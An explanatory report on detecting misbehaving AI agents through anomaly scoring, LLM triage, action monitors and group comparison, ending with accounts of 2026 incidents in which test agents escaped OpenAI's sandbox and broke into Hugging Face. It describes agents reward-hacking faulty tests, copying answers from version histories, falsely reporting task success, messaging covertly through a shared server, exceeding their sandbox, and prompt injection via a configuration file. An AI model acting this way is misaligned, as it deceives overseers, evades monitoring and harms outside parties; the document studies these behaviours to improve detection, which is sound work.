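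*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the base-rate problem still affected anomaly detection, and that researchers had no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needed to be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a real security operations center, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent of the alerts, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks, and another 27 percent came from attempts that failed.

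Forty-nine percent of the alerts correctly matched their target pattern, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. More precise patterns would not have prevented these alerts.

### How many alerts people can review

An alert budget is the number of false alarms that human reviewers have time to read each day. Companies can compare detectors more fairly by counting how many attacks each one finds before it uses up this budget. A detector that must raise 5,000 alerts a day to reach 90 percent recall is no use to a team that can't read that many.

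Axelsson predicted that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this prediction. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which the agent kept asking for permission to run commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced one of the commands with a clearly dangerous one.

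Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The testers were not security analysts, and people interrupted during a coding task may click through requests faster than someone whose job is to read alerts. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace these requests with the classifier by default. But the decline within sessions suggests that reviewers miss more real cases as false alarms accumulate. The base-rate calculation leaves this out because it counts an attack as detected once the software flags it.

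### A simulated company with ten false alarms a day

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared many kinds of detector on this basis. It used a simulated company, modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, with 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services such as mail, search and backups. Together they produced about 415,000 events a day in 35 kinds of log.

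The simulation had 26 types of attack, including an engineer using emergency access when there was no emergency and a service reading an entire customer database. Canale also included harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as engineers responding to a real incident. He ran the detectors on ten versions of the company for 36 hours each, using the first 12 hours for learning. He then measured the share of attacks each detector found while raising at most ten false alarms a day.

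| Detector | False alarms a day at its own threshold | Recall at that threshold | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns of known attacks | 4,640 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Model of the order of events | 14,000 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Baselines for each account, device and service | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Isolation forest | 270 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Rules with exceptions for harmless activity | 62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
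| Tuned fusion | 11 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The baselines look for novelty and unusual volume, as UEBA products do. An isolation forest, a machine-learning method, looks for activity that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. Both found a substantial share of the attacks at their own thresholds, but almost none within the budget.

However, the baselines had only 12 hours to learn before scoring began, while most of Exabeam's need about 14 days. They kept learning afterwards, but much of what they flagged as new was probably routine activity that hadn't come up yet. Canale also did not test peer-group comparisons, which most UEBA products use.

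Fusion did much better by combining weak signals into one risk score per account, with less weight for frequent signals, as in Lin's system at Exabeam. If a signal has an initial score s between 0 and 1, and its rule fires f times a day, its weight is:

w = s / (1 + f / 10)

The signal then raises the account's risk from r to:

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Suppose an account with no current risk triggers two rules in turn. The first has a score of 0.8 and fires twice a day, which gives it a weight of 0.67. The second has a score of 0.6 and fires ten times a day, which gives it a weight of 0.3. Together they raise the account's risk to about 0.77, above the alert threshold of 0.7. If the first rule fired 100 times a day, its weight would be 0.07 and the risk would reach only 0.35. Risk also halves every six hours. Compared with a milder discount for frequent signals, this formula cut false alarms from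 290 to 30 a day with the same recall, even before tuning.

The discount can also hide attacks. In a separate test, fusion detected 70 percent of attacks that used new malicious programs. When employees also installed 300 new harmless programs a day, it detected only 5 percent, because the rule for new programs fired so often that it carried almost no weight. Agents that constantly open new files or contact new servers could make first-access signals useless in the same way.

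Graph fusion also passes 40 percent of a signal's weight to linked accounts and devices. If an employee's laptop behaves oddly and a program the employee started later does too, the evidence from both adds up. The links raised recall within the budget from 0.62 to 0.81 for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, but only from 0.63 to 0.66 for attacks confined to one layer.

### People and machine accounts

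Canale's appendices report separate results for people and for "non-human identities", meaning services, jobs, machines and their credentials. Baselines at their own threshold detected 57 percent of the attacks involving people's accounts but only 38 percent of those involving non-human identities. An untuned version of graph fusion detected the most attacks involving non-human identities, 58 percent, but raised 688 false alarms a day across the whole company.

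A gap in coverage explains much of this difference, which seems to contradict the idea that machine accounts are easier to profile. Three of the eight attack types involving non-human identities were bulk reading or copying, which appeared only in a log that no baseline measured. If the eight types were equally common, the baselines' recall on the other five would be about 61 percent, slightly higher than for people.

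When Canale added baselines for these volumes, graph fusion found 29 of the 39 attacks of these types with no extra false alarms. The new baselines compared each volume with the same account's activity at the same hour of the day. A version that ignored the hour found only 24 of the attacks and raised false alarms about nightly backups. Large backups also widened the normal range for the whole day, which hid unusual copying at other times.

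The hour can substitute for the task because backups run on a schedule. None of the simulated services resembles an assistant that gets different requests throughout the day, so these results are probably optimistic for general-purpose agents.

### More activity, new attacks and real logs

When Canale increased the simulated company's people and traffic tenfold, one fusion system's recall within ten false alarms a day fell from 0.62 to 0.32, because there was ten times as much harmless activity that could trigger false alarms. The baselines' false alarms rose from 318 to about 2,700 a day. A company could start ten times as many agents in an afternoon without adding anyone to read the alerts, whereas its workforce rarely grows that much in a year.

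The detectors also struggled with unfamiliar attacks. Canale set the rules and their exceptions using 16 attack types, then tested them on ten others. His complete system, which adds a language model to graph fusion, detected 88 percent of the familiar attacks but only 17 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Part of the drop is because the unfamiliar group included the three types of bulk copying that no baseline measured. Even so, the system's baselines didn't make up for the missing rules, which weakens Abnormal AI's argument that a baseline can detect actions nobody thought to prohibit.

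Results on real logs were worse. Canale used 58 days of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which authorized testers staged attacks. The baselines flagged so many first-time logins that they raised about 32,000 false alarms a day. Even with a budget of 100, the detectors found the testers' activity only once. That alert covered 19 of the 169 attack cases and depended on an extra signal from a neural network. The laboratory's data had only one kind of log and no records linking people to their devices, so the fusion systems had little to combine.

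With a limit of ten false alarms a day, baselines found 53 percent of the insiders in the CERT dataset, 7 percent in Canale's simulation and none at Los Alamos. The 30 days they had to learn on CERT may explain part of the difference, but the results also support the criticism that CERT's innocent employees are unrealistically orderly.

Canale worked alone and published his code and results, so others can check them. His simulation makes detection easier in one respect, because every system keeps complete logs and the links between accounts are known. Removing the list of who owns which device increased fusion's false alarms by 64 percent. Missing links like these would be a serious problem when monitoring agents that appear under a different name in every log.

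The ten-alarm measure also overstates the detectors' performance, because it uses the correct answers to find each one's best threshold. With a threshold set in advance, tuned graph fusion still had a recall of 0.71, but it averaged 10.9 false alarms a day and exceeded the budget in three of seven tests.

The simulated company also suffers about 35 attacks a day, which is unrealistically many for 200 people. This makes the alerts look much more worth reading, though it doesn't directly affect recall within a fixed budget. Graph fusion finds about 25 attacks a day alongside its ten false alarms. If the company had one attack a month, reviewers would read about 300 false alarms for a 71 percent chance of finding it.

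### Combining detectors in series

Using two detectors in series can reduce false alarms, because the second checks only what the first flags and people see only what both flag. If the detectors make independent mistakes, their false positive rates multiply. Two detectors with a rate of 1 percent each would together have a rate of 0.01 percent, which is what the company with a million runs needs. Their recalls multiply too, so two detectors that each catch 80 percent of attacks would together catch 64 percent.

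In practice, the detectors' mistakes are rarely independent, because a legitimate but unusual run that triggers the first is more likely than an average run to trigger the second. Canale tested this arrangement by having a language model triage the alerts from a fusion system. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and background information, such as the employee's role and usual hours. If the model was at least 70 percent confident that the activity was harmless, the system dismissed the alert.

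The triage model reduced false alarms from 33 a day to about 3, but it dismissed every alert for many of the 39 attacks the fusion system had detected. A small Gemini model missed 17 of these attacks (44 percent), which lowered overall recall from 0.53 to 0.30. The stronger Gemini 4 missed 12 (31 percent), which lowered recall to 0.37. Attackers can also mislead a triage model by planting text in the records it reads.

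A team that could handle at most ten false alarms a day would have found more attacks without either model. Raising the fusion system's threshold to stay within that limit gave a recall of 0.41 in the same test, though finding the right threshold required knowing which events were attacks.

If triage performed this way on the million agent runs, it would leave about 1,000 false alarms, which is still ten times the budget of 100. It would also keep only 5 of the 8 detected attacks, so half of the ten attacks would be missing from the queue.

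Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to check actions before its programming tool, Claude Code, carries them out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reconsiders only the actions it flagged, this time with written reasoning. The table shows the results of each stage.

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
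|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95 percent of the false positives but also dismissed about 11 percent of the dangerous actions the first had caught. This is a much better trade-off than in Canale's test, though the tasks differed and 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

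False positives are also less of a problem in this system because most of them never reach a person. When the software blocks an action, the agent is notified and looks for another way to do the task. The software asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 0.4 percent, about 12 percent of runs with 33 checked tool calls would have at least one mistaken block. That would be far too many for a security team to investigate, but an agent can usually recover by itself. This works only for checks made before an action. If an action is flagged after the run is over, someone has to decide whether it did any harm.

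### Limiting what the triage model can dismiss

Canale reduced the losses by limiting which alerts the triage model could dismiss. His complete system sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can dismiss any other alert only if its confidence is at least 90 percent. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks before triage, and 102 of those would reach analysts regardless of the model's output.

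Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 attacks and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It dismissed many alerts about real attacks, but graph fusion had raised several for each of those attacks, and at least one always remained. The model was less reliable in three new simulations, where it lost four attacks and overall recall was 0.57.

Most of the improvement in recall came from giving the model better alerts. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept alerts for 37 percent of all attacks when they came from ordinary fusion and 67 percent when they came from tuned graph fusion, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. Graph fusion without a model also caught 67 percent of attacks, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. The model therefore saved analysts some work but did not help them find more attacks.

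Training a triage model also requires a decision about how bad each mistake is. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for dismissing a false alarm and a penalty of 1 for dismissing an attack. Sending an attack to a person earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the expected rewards are:

- Dismissing it: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
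- Sending it to a person: 0.5p

The incentive therefore favors dismissing an alert whenever p is below 0.4. In the example with a million runs, only 0.08 percent of the alerts are real, so a model that followed this incentive would dismiss almost every alert.

Before this stage of training, the model dismissed 36 percent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it dismissed 43 to 86 percent across six training runs. Canale suggests that the reward may have caused the increase but could not confirm it. Making the penalty for dismissing an attack five times larger gave mixed results.

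### Combining detectors in parallel

Detectors can also work in parallel, with each checking everything and either able to raise an alert. This increases recall. If one detector catches 70 percent of attacks, the other catches 60 percent and their misses are independent, the combined recall is:

1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.6) = 0.88

The drawback of using two detectors is that their false alarms add up. If each has a false positive rate of 1 percent and they rarely flag the same harmless run, together they would raise almost 20,000 false alarms in a million runs.

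Adding a noisy detector to a combination of detectors can lower recall when the number of false alarms is capped. In one of Canale's simulations, adding a model of event order to the combined detectors raised recall from 0.53 to 0.62 but increased false alarms from 33 to 275 a day. With false alarms capped at ten a day, recall fell from 0.41 to 0.03 because the new alerts displaced better ones.

The 0.88 figure also depends heavily on the detectors' misses being independent. Out of 100 attacks, one detector catches 70 and the other 60. If their misses are independent, both catch the same 42, so together they catch 70 + 60 − 42 = 88. If the weaker detector caught only attacks that the stronger one also caught, the total would be 70, and the weaker detector would add only false alarms. If each caught everything the other missed, the total would be 100.

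Anthropic's experiment with paid testers makes it possible to check this assumption for one pair of detectors, a person and a classifier. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6 percent of those 116, or about 16, but they caught only 6. The commands that the classifier allowed apparently tended to look harmless to people too, so using both added less protection than it would have if their mistakes were independent.

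Detectors are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. Anthropic's classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's chain of thought. It could therefore catch a dangerous action even if the agent concealed its reasons. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could also catch a harmful plan behind an action that looks innocent.

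Anomaly scoring and model-based monitoring also use different evidence, but a company would have to test them on the same attacks to learn how often both miss the same one. An attacker who copies a few customer records during each ordinary support request could evade both, because the number of queries would be normal and each query would seem to fit the task.

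## Whether agent misbehavior looks unusual

Anomaly detection works only if harmful runs differ from harmless ones in something the software measures. How much they differ depends partly on what went wrong. In an attack, an outsider feeds the agent instructions or false data that change what it does. In an error, the agent tries to do its job and fails, perhaps by calling the wrong tool or giving up early. In deliberate misconduct, the agent knowingly breaks a rule to reach a goal, such as passing a test it can't pass honestly. Most published tests cover attacks and errors, so a detector with excellent results may never have been tested on an agent that chose to break a rule.

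### Attacks on agents with a fixed routine

Attacks are easiest to see when an agent normally follows the same steps. TraceAegis, the tool that Liu and colleagues built to learn the order and content of an agent's tool calls, did well on two such agents. With the language model DeepSeek-V3 writing and applying its rules, it caught 289 of 300 abnormal runs by the clinic agent and flagged about 10 of 300 harmless ones. For the purchasing agent, it caught 280 of 300 and flagged about 21 of 300. (The clinic agent therefore had the higher F1 score, although the paper's introduction gives the two scores in the opposite order.)

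These false positive rates, about 3 and 7 percent, are far too high for a company with a million runs a day.

Half of the abnormal runs broke the usual sequence of tools, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with broken sequences and 130 of the 150 with familiar ones. DeepSeek-V3 without the learned rules caught 143 of the broken sequences and 84 of the familiar ones, so knowledge of normal behavior helped most when the sequence looked ordinary.

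Some abnormal runs began with a request outside the agent's job, such as searching for sensitive files, and others began with a tool response that contained hidden commands. In many of the familiar sequences, the researchers had corrupted a tool so that it recommended, for example, a psychiatrist for back pain, and the agent faithfully passed on the bad advice. None of these cases tests whether the software would notice an agent that disobeyed its instructions on its own initiative.

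Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws. The agent normally collects background information, prepares it, analyzes the code, checks its findings by running the software and writes a report. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read, which made it write the report before checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such staged disruptions, but the paper gives no false positive rate for this test.

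TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned between tools. This suits a stable routine, but if the learning data included an attacker's run, TraceAegis could keep accepting the sequence in that run indefinitely.

### Errors in otherwise ordinary runs

Errors can be harder to find because nobody has tampered with the agent's instructions or tools. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect such errors. They took about 32,000 correct runs, altered one step in a copy of each, and had another model continue from there. The alterations included faulty reasoning, pointless loops, and continuing after the task was finished or had become impossible.

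The trained model, also called TrajAD, had a recall of 82.5 percent, and 82.9 percent of its alerts were correct. Half of the test runs were normal, so it flagged about 17 percent of the normal ones. If only 1 percent of runs contained an error, fewer than 5 percent of its alerts would be correct. It identified the first faulty step in 54 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the same model before training.

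The way the researchers made the data may have helped TrajAD detect faulty runs. A model wrote the continuations of the faulty runs but no part of the normal ones, so TrajAD could have learned partly to recognize that model's style. TrajAD also trained on the same kinds of error it was tested on, so the test is a poor guide to how well it would detect errors nobody has anticipated.

A method that learns only from successful runs comes closer to a behavioral baseline. Tests of such methods often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the same measure as the AUC in the tests on employees. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a bad case scores higher than a good one.

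Suppose three bad runs have anomaly scores of 9, 6 and 2, and three good runs have scores of 5, 3 and 1. If each bad run is paired with each good run, the bad run scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad runs are, which makes tests easier to compare but leaves out the base-rate problem.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained their method, OAT, on about 100 successful runs. It uses a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. OAT learns how the activations change from step to step when a task goes well. It then scores each step of a new run by the squared distance between the actual activations and the ones it expects:

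score of step t = ‖actual activations at t − expected activations at t‖²

On 88 failed runs, OAT found 48 percent of the faulty steps, and 44 percent of the steps it flagged were faulty. GPT-5, asked to name the faulty steps, found 18 percent, and 22 percent of its answers were correct. Picking one step at random was correct 28 percent of the time. OAT's AUROC was 0.63, slightly above the 0.59 of an isolation forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector that Canale also tested. On a second set of failures, from teams of agents, OAT's AUROC was 0.76, but only 18 percent of the steps it flagged were the decisive error.

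These figures apply to runs already known to have failed. OAT's threshold is set so that about a fifth of the steps in successful runs exceed it. A successful run with 33 steps would therefore have about seven flagged steps. OAT can help a developer find where a failed run went wrong, but at this threshold it couldn't pick out the failed runs from a day's runs.

### Omissions and false claims of success

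Some errors hardly change a trace. Suppose the invoice agent has 30 invoices to reconcile, stops after 24 and writes its usual summary. The trace is slightly shorter than last month's, but having fewer invoices would also shorten it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calls this an omission, meaning that the agent stops while it could still reach the goal.

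Researchers tested detectors on 660 runs in which an agent served simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent succeeded in 64 runs. Of the 596 failures, 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable, and the rest were omissions.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.67 |
| Rare patterns in a graph of the run | 0.62 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
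| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| Another model's judgment of whether the run failed | 0.43 |
| The agent's activations | 0.79 |

Counting steps did at least as well as the two detectors built to find anomalies in agent runs, which look for cycles and rare patterns. An agent can stop early without repeating itself or doing anything unusual. Length is also an unreliable signal, since failed airline runs tended to have longer transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.74, while failed shop runs were slightly shorter than successful ones.

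The best detector used a z-score like the one for an employee's file reads, but calculated it over thousands of activations at once. If the model has d activations, and successful runs give each one a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the score of a step is:

z = √(average over the d activations of ((activation − μ) / σ)²)

A run's score is the score of its most unusual step. A baseline can detect some omissions if it measures the right thing. But when Naagarajan and Streif removed every run in which a tool had reported an error, the AUROC fell to 0.62. Companies also generally can't read the activations of models they rent from OpenAI or Anthropic.

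At a threshold that flags 10 percent of successful runs, 25 percent of alerts would be correct if 5 percent of runs failed. If only 1 percent failed, 6 percent of alerts would be correct. Both figures imply that the threshold catches about 63 percent of failed runs. The failures in this test were mistakes, but an agent that deliberately skipped a security check could leave much the same trace as one that overlooked it.

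*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested model-based monitors, which read what the agent wrote, on cases of false success. In these cases, an agent reports that it has finished a task but the database shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists. Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models and found 616 cases of false success among the 1,730 failures.

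Five models served as monitors, each with five prompts. Some also received the full task specification. None had an AUROC above 0.65 when distinguishing false success from real success. The monitors tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work, and they rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. Checking whether a refund exists also differs from recognizing a theft.

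A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best monitor. Half of its alerts were wrong, so it flagged about 5 percent of the successful runs.

False success therefore has a recognizable pattern, but the classifier needed labeled examples to learn it. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. In a second benchmark, where agents used personal apps, the pattern was reading data repeatedly and then reporting success without changing anything. Reading data isn't unusual, so a detector that looked only for rare actions might have missed it. For important tasks, Advani recommends checking the agent's claims against the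 state of the system, such as by looking up the refund in the airline example.

### Comparing groups of runs

Deliberate misconduct may be common in one group of runs and rare in another. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such differences instead of rare actions. The groups might be different models doing the same tasks, or one model doing two kinds of task.

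Hodoscope splits each run into single tool calls. A language model summarizes what each call did and why, leaving out project-specific names so that searches of two different programs receive nearly the same description. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses these lists to place every action on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

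Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. For group g at point p, it calculates:

difference = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

or, with K groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p), summed over every other group h

Suppose the density at one point on the map is 0.08 for model A, 0.01 for model B and 0.03 for model C. The average for B and C is 0.02, so the difference for A is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, which means A does something here much more than the others. Hodoscope suggests reviewing actions with a large difference first. It also favors actions far from those already reviewed, so that the reviewer doesn't read many versions of the same thing. The reviewer then decides whether the behavior is a problem.

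Hodoscope exposed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software library and asks agents to rewrite it. The library's version history still contained the original code. Hodoscope compared 15 models and showed that MiniMax-M2.5 read the history unusually often and copied the answers from it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. Four other models lost about 12 points each.

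About 17 percent of MiniMax-M2.5's actions in this test involved the version history, so a baseline built from its own runs would have classed the trick as normal. The trick did stand out in comparison with other models.

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a person would have to review before finding the first confirmed case of misbehavior. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They also used runs by the model iQuest-Coder, which had copied answers from version histories too. The table gives averages over ten trials.

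| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the review work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The standard method, which looked for actions that didn't fit the other groups' clusters, did worse than random order on the iQuest-Coder runs, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its best setting. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, the misbehavior formed such a dense cluster that reviewing the model's most typical actions first worked almost as well.

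These numbers measure how quickly a reviewer finds one example, not what share of the misbehavior the tool would find. Zhong and colleagues deliberately don't report recall or a false positive rate, because a person using Hodoscope judges whether the behavior is misconduct. Hodoscope is therefore more useful for discovering a new kind of misconduct than for checking every run.

Anomaly detection can also find misbehavior that a monitor wouldn't recognize. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action by iQuest-Coder, which had looked up an answer in the version history. Claude described the action as "a routine investigation step." After they explained the trick, it classified the same action as a problem. This was a single example, but it illustrates a weakness of monitors that must identify what counts as cheating in a particular setting.

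A company could add Hodoscope's discoveries to its monitor's instructions, but this can make detection worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several monitors. On ImpossibleBench, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.71, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.97 to 0.93. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell from 86 to 58 percent. The examples may have made it focus too narrowly on those six patterns.

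### Faults that every copy shares

Hodoscope needs a group that behaves differently from the others. If every group misbehaves equally often, the difference between their densities is close to zero. Peer-group comparison has the same weakness, and copies of one model are especially likely to share a fault because they have the same training and often the same instructions.

Suppose a company compares 200 copies of an agent on whether each one cheated. The z-score of a copy that cheated depends only on the share of copies that cheated, as with a rare task in a pooled baseline. If that share is p, the z-score is √((1 − p) / p).

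If one of 200 copies of an agent cheats, its z-score is about 14. Each cheating copy's z-score falls to 3 if 20 cheat, 1 if half cheat, and 0.25 if 94 percent cheat. At 94 percent, each honest copy is about four standard deviations below the mean, so software that flagged large departures in either direction would report the honest copies.

That 94 percent comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another, using 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited code written specially to pass the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Cheating here is closer to deliberate misconduct than the attacks and errors in most other tests,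 because the agents had been given the rule.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each agent could see the code its teammates submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, before there was any code to copy, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without it. A small change in shared instructions can therefore shift the behavior of many copies of an agent at once.

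Detecting a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, another copy of the agents' model reviewed the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated, most of them after seeing one clearly marked as rejected. A company that catches an agent cheating may therefore need to remove its work from places where other agents can read it, though Vaid didn't test whether this helps.

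The habit of cheating could also carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, at 39 percent compared with 32 percent.

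To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. In each network, one agent was assigned to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. This time, no submissions were marked as accepted. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

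The gap between 44 and 2 percent may overstate the neighbors' influence, because a problem that tempted one agent to cheat probably tempted its neighbors as well. The experiments that randomly varied what agents saw are stronger evidence of copying. The spread also had a limit, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved to a second problem.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and usually started with a cheat Vaid had planted. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary company work. The size of the effect also varied among other models, with one accepted cheat raising the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

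A log of tool calls might not reveal this kind of cheating even in one agent. Honest and dishonest agents had the same five tools, for listing, reading and writing files, running the tests and submitting the code. They differed in the code they wrote. Software would have to examine that code, or run it against hidden tests, to get anything useful to compare.

With such a measure, a company could look for a sudden change across the whole group. If 7 percent of copies cheated last week and 94 percent do today, comparing today's copies with last week's would reveal a change that comparing them with one another would miss. The company could also isolate some copies from the others' work and use Hodoscope to compare the two groups. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it follows from Vaid's finding that the same model behaves very differently alone and in a team.

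Comparing an agent with isolated copies of itself would not reveal a fault that came from the model's training, because the copies would have it too. A different model might provide the contrast. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

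## What caught misbehaving agents in two real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and a real software project on the internet. Nobody had told the agents to do either. Most tests of detectors use staged attacks, so these incidents are rare evidence of what catches agents that misbehave on their own.

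### Early warnings at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access, but let them download software packages from a shared internal server. It had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings before the intrusion. Around May 26, weeks before the tests that led to it, an internal team noticed an agent using the shared server as a message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access.

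On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which accept connections. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use made the server fail. An alert the next day led to a formal incident response, and staff found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a replacement. Testing resumed on July 7. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although staff had come across it eight days earlier.

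Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. They were still copying source code early on Monday, July 13, the day Hugging Face shut them out, so they had access for at least 44 hours.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its anomaly detection software raised the alarm. A language model separates real threats from everyday noise in the security signals, and a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. This is the clearest success for anomaly detection in either incident, but it came from a combination of methods. Hugging Face doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises, or whether any single signal would have been enough.

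Correlation probably mattered because the agents spread their activity widely. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Around 700 agents took part, so they averaged about 25 actions each. Hugging Face says the attack came from many short-lived environments. Software that scored each source separately would have had little history to learn from and, in many cases, little activity to score.

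Hugging Face had data about its own servers and accounts, but it had never seen the agents before and didn't know whose they were, so it couldn't compare them with their past behavior. A server that processes datasets has a narrow job, so its normal behavior should be much easier to learn than an agent's. If a departure from that behavior revealed the intrusion, the incident supports building baselines for the systems that agents use, even when the agents are too variable to profile.

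It is unclear how quickly the first signal reached a person. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that severe alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have delayed the response.

When Hugging Face began to investigate, it tried to analyze the attack with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. A company that plans to use a commercial model as a monitor should check that the model will process records like these.

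### OpenAI's alert on July 19

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, when it still did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests about accounts and permissions, involving roles (sets of permissions) that belonged to the shared software server. As at Hugging Face, the alert concerned part of the company's infrastructure, not a particular agent's profile. OpenAI doesn't say whether the tool used a learned baseline or a fixed rule.

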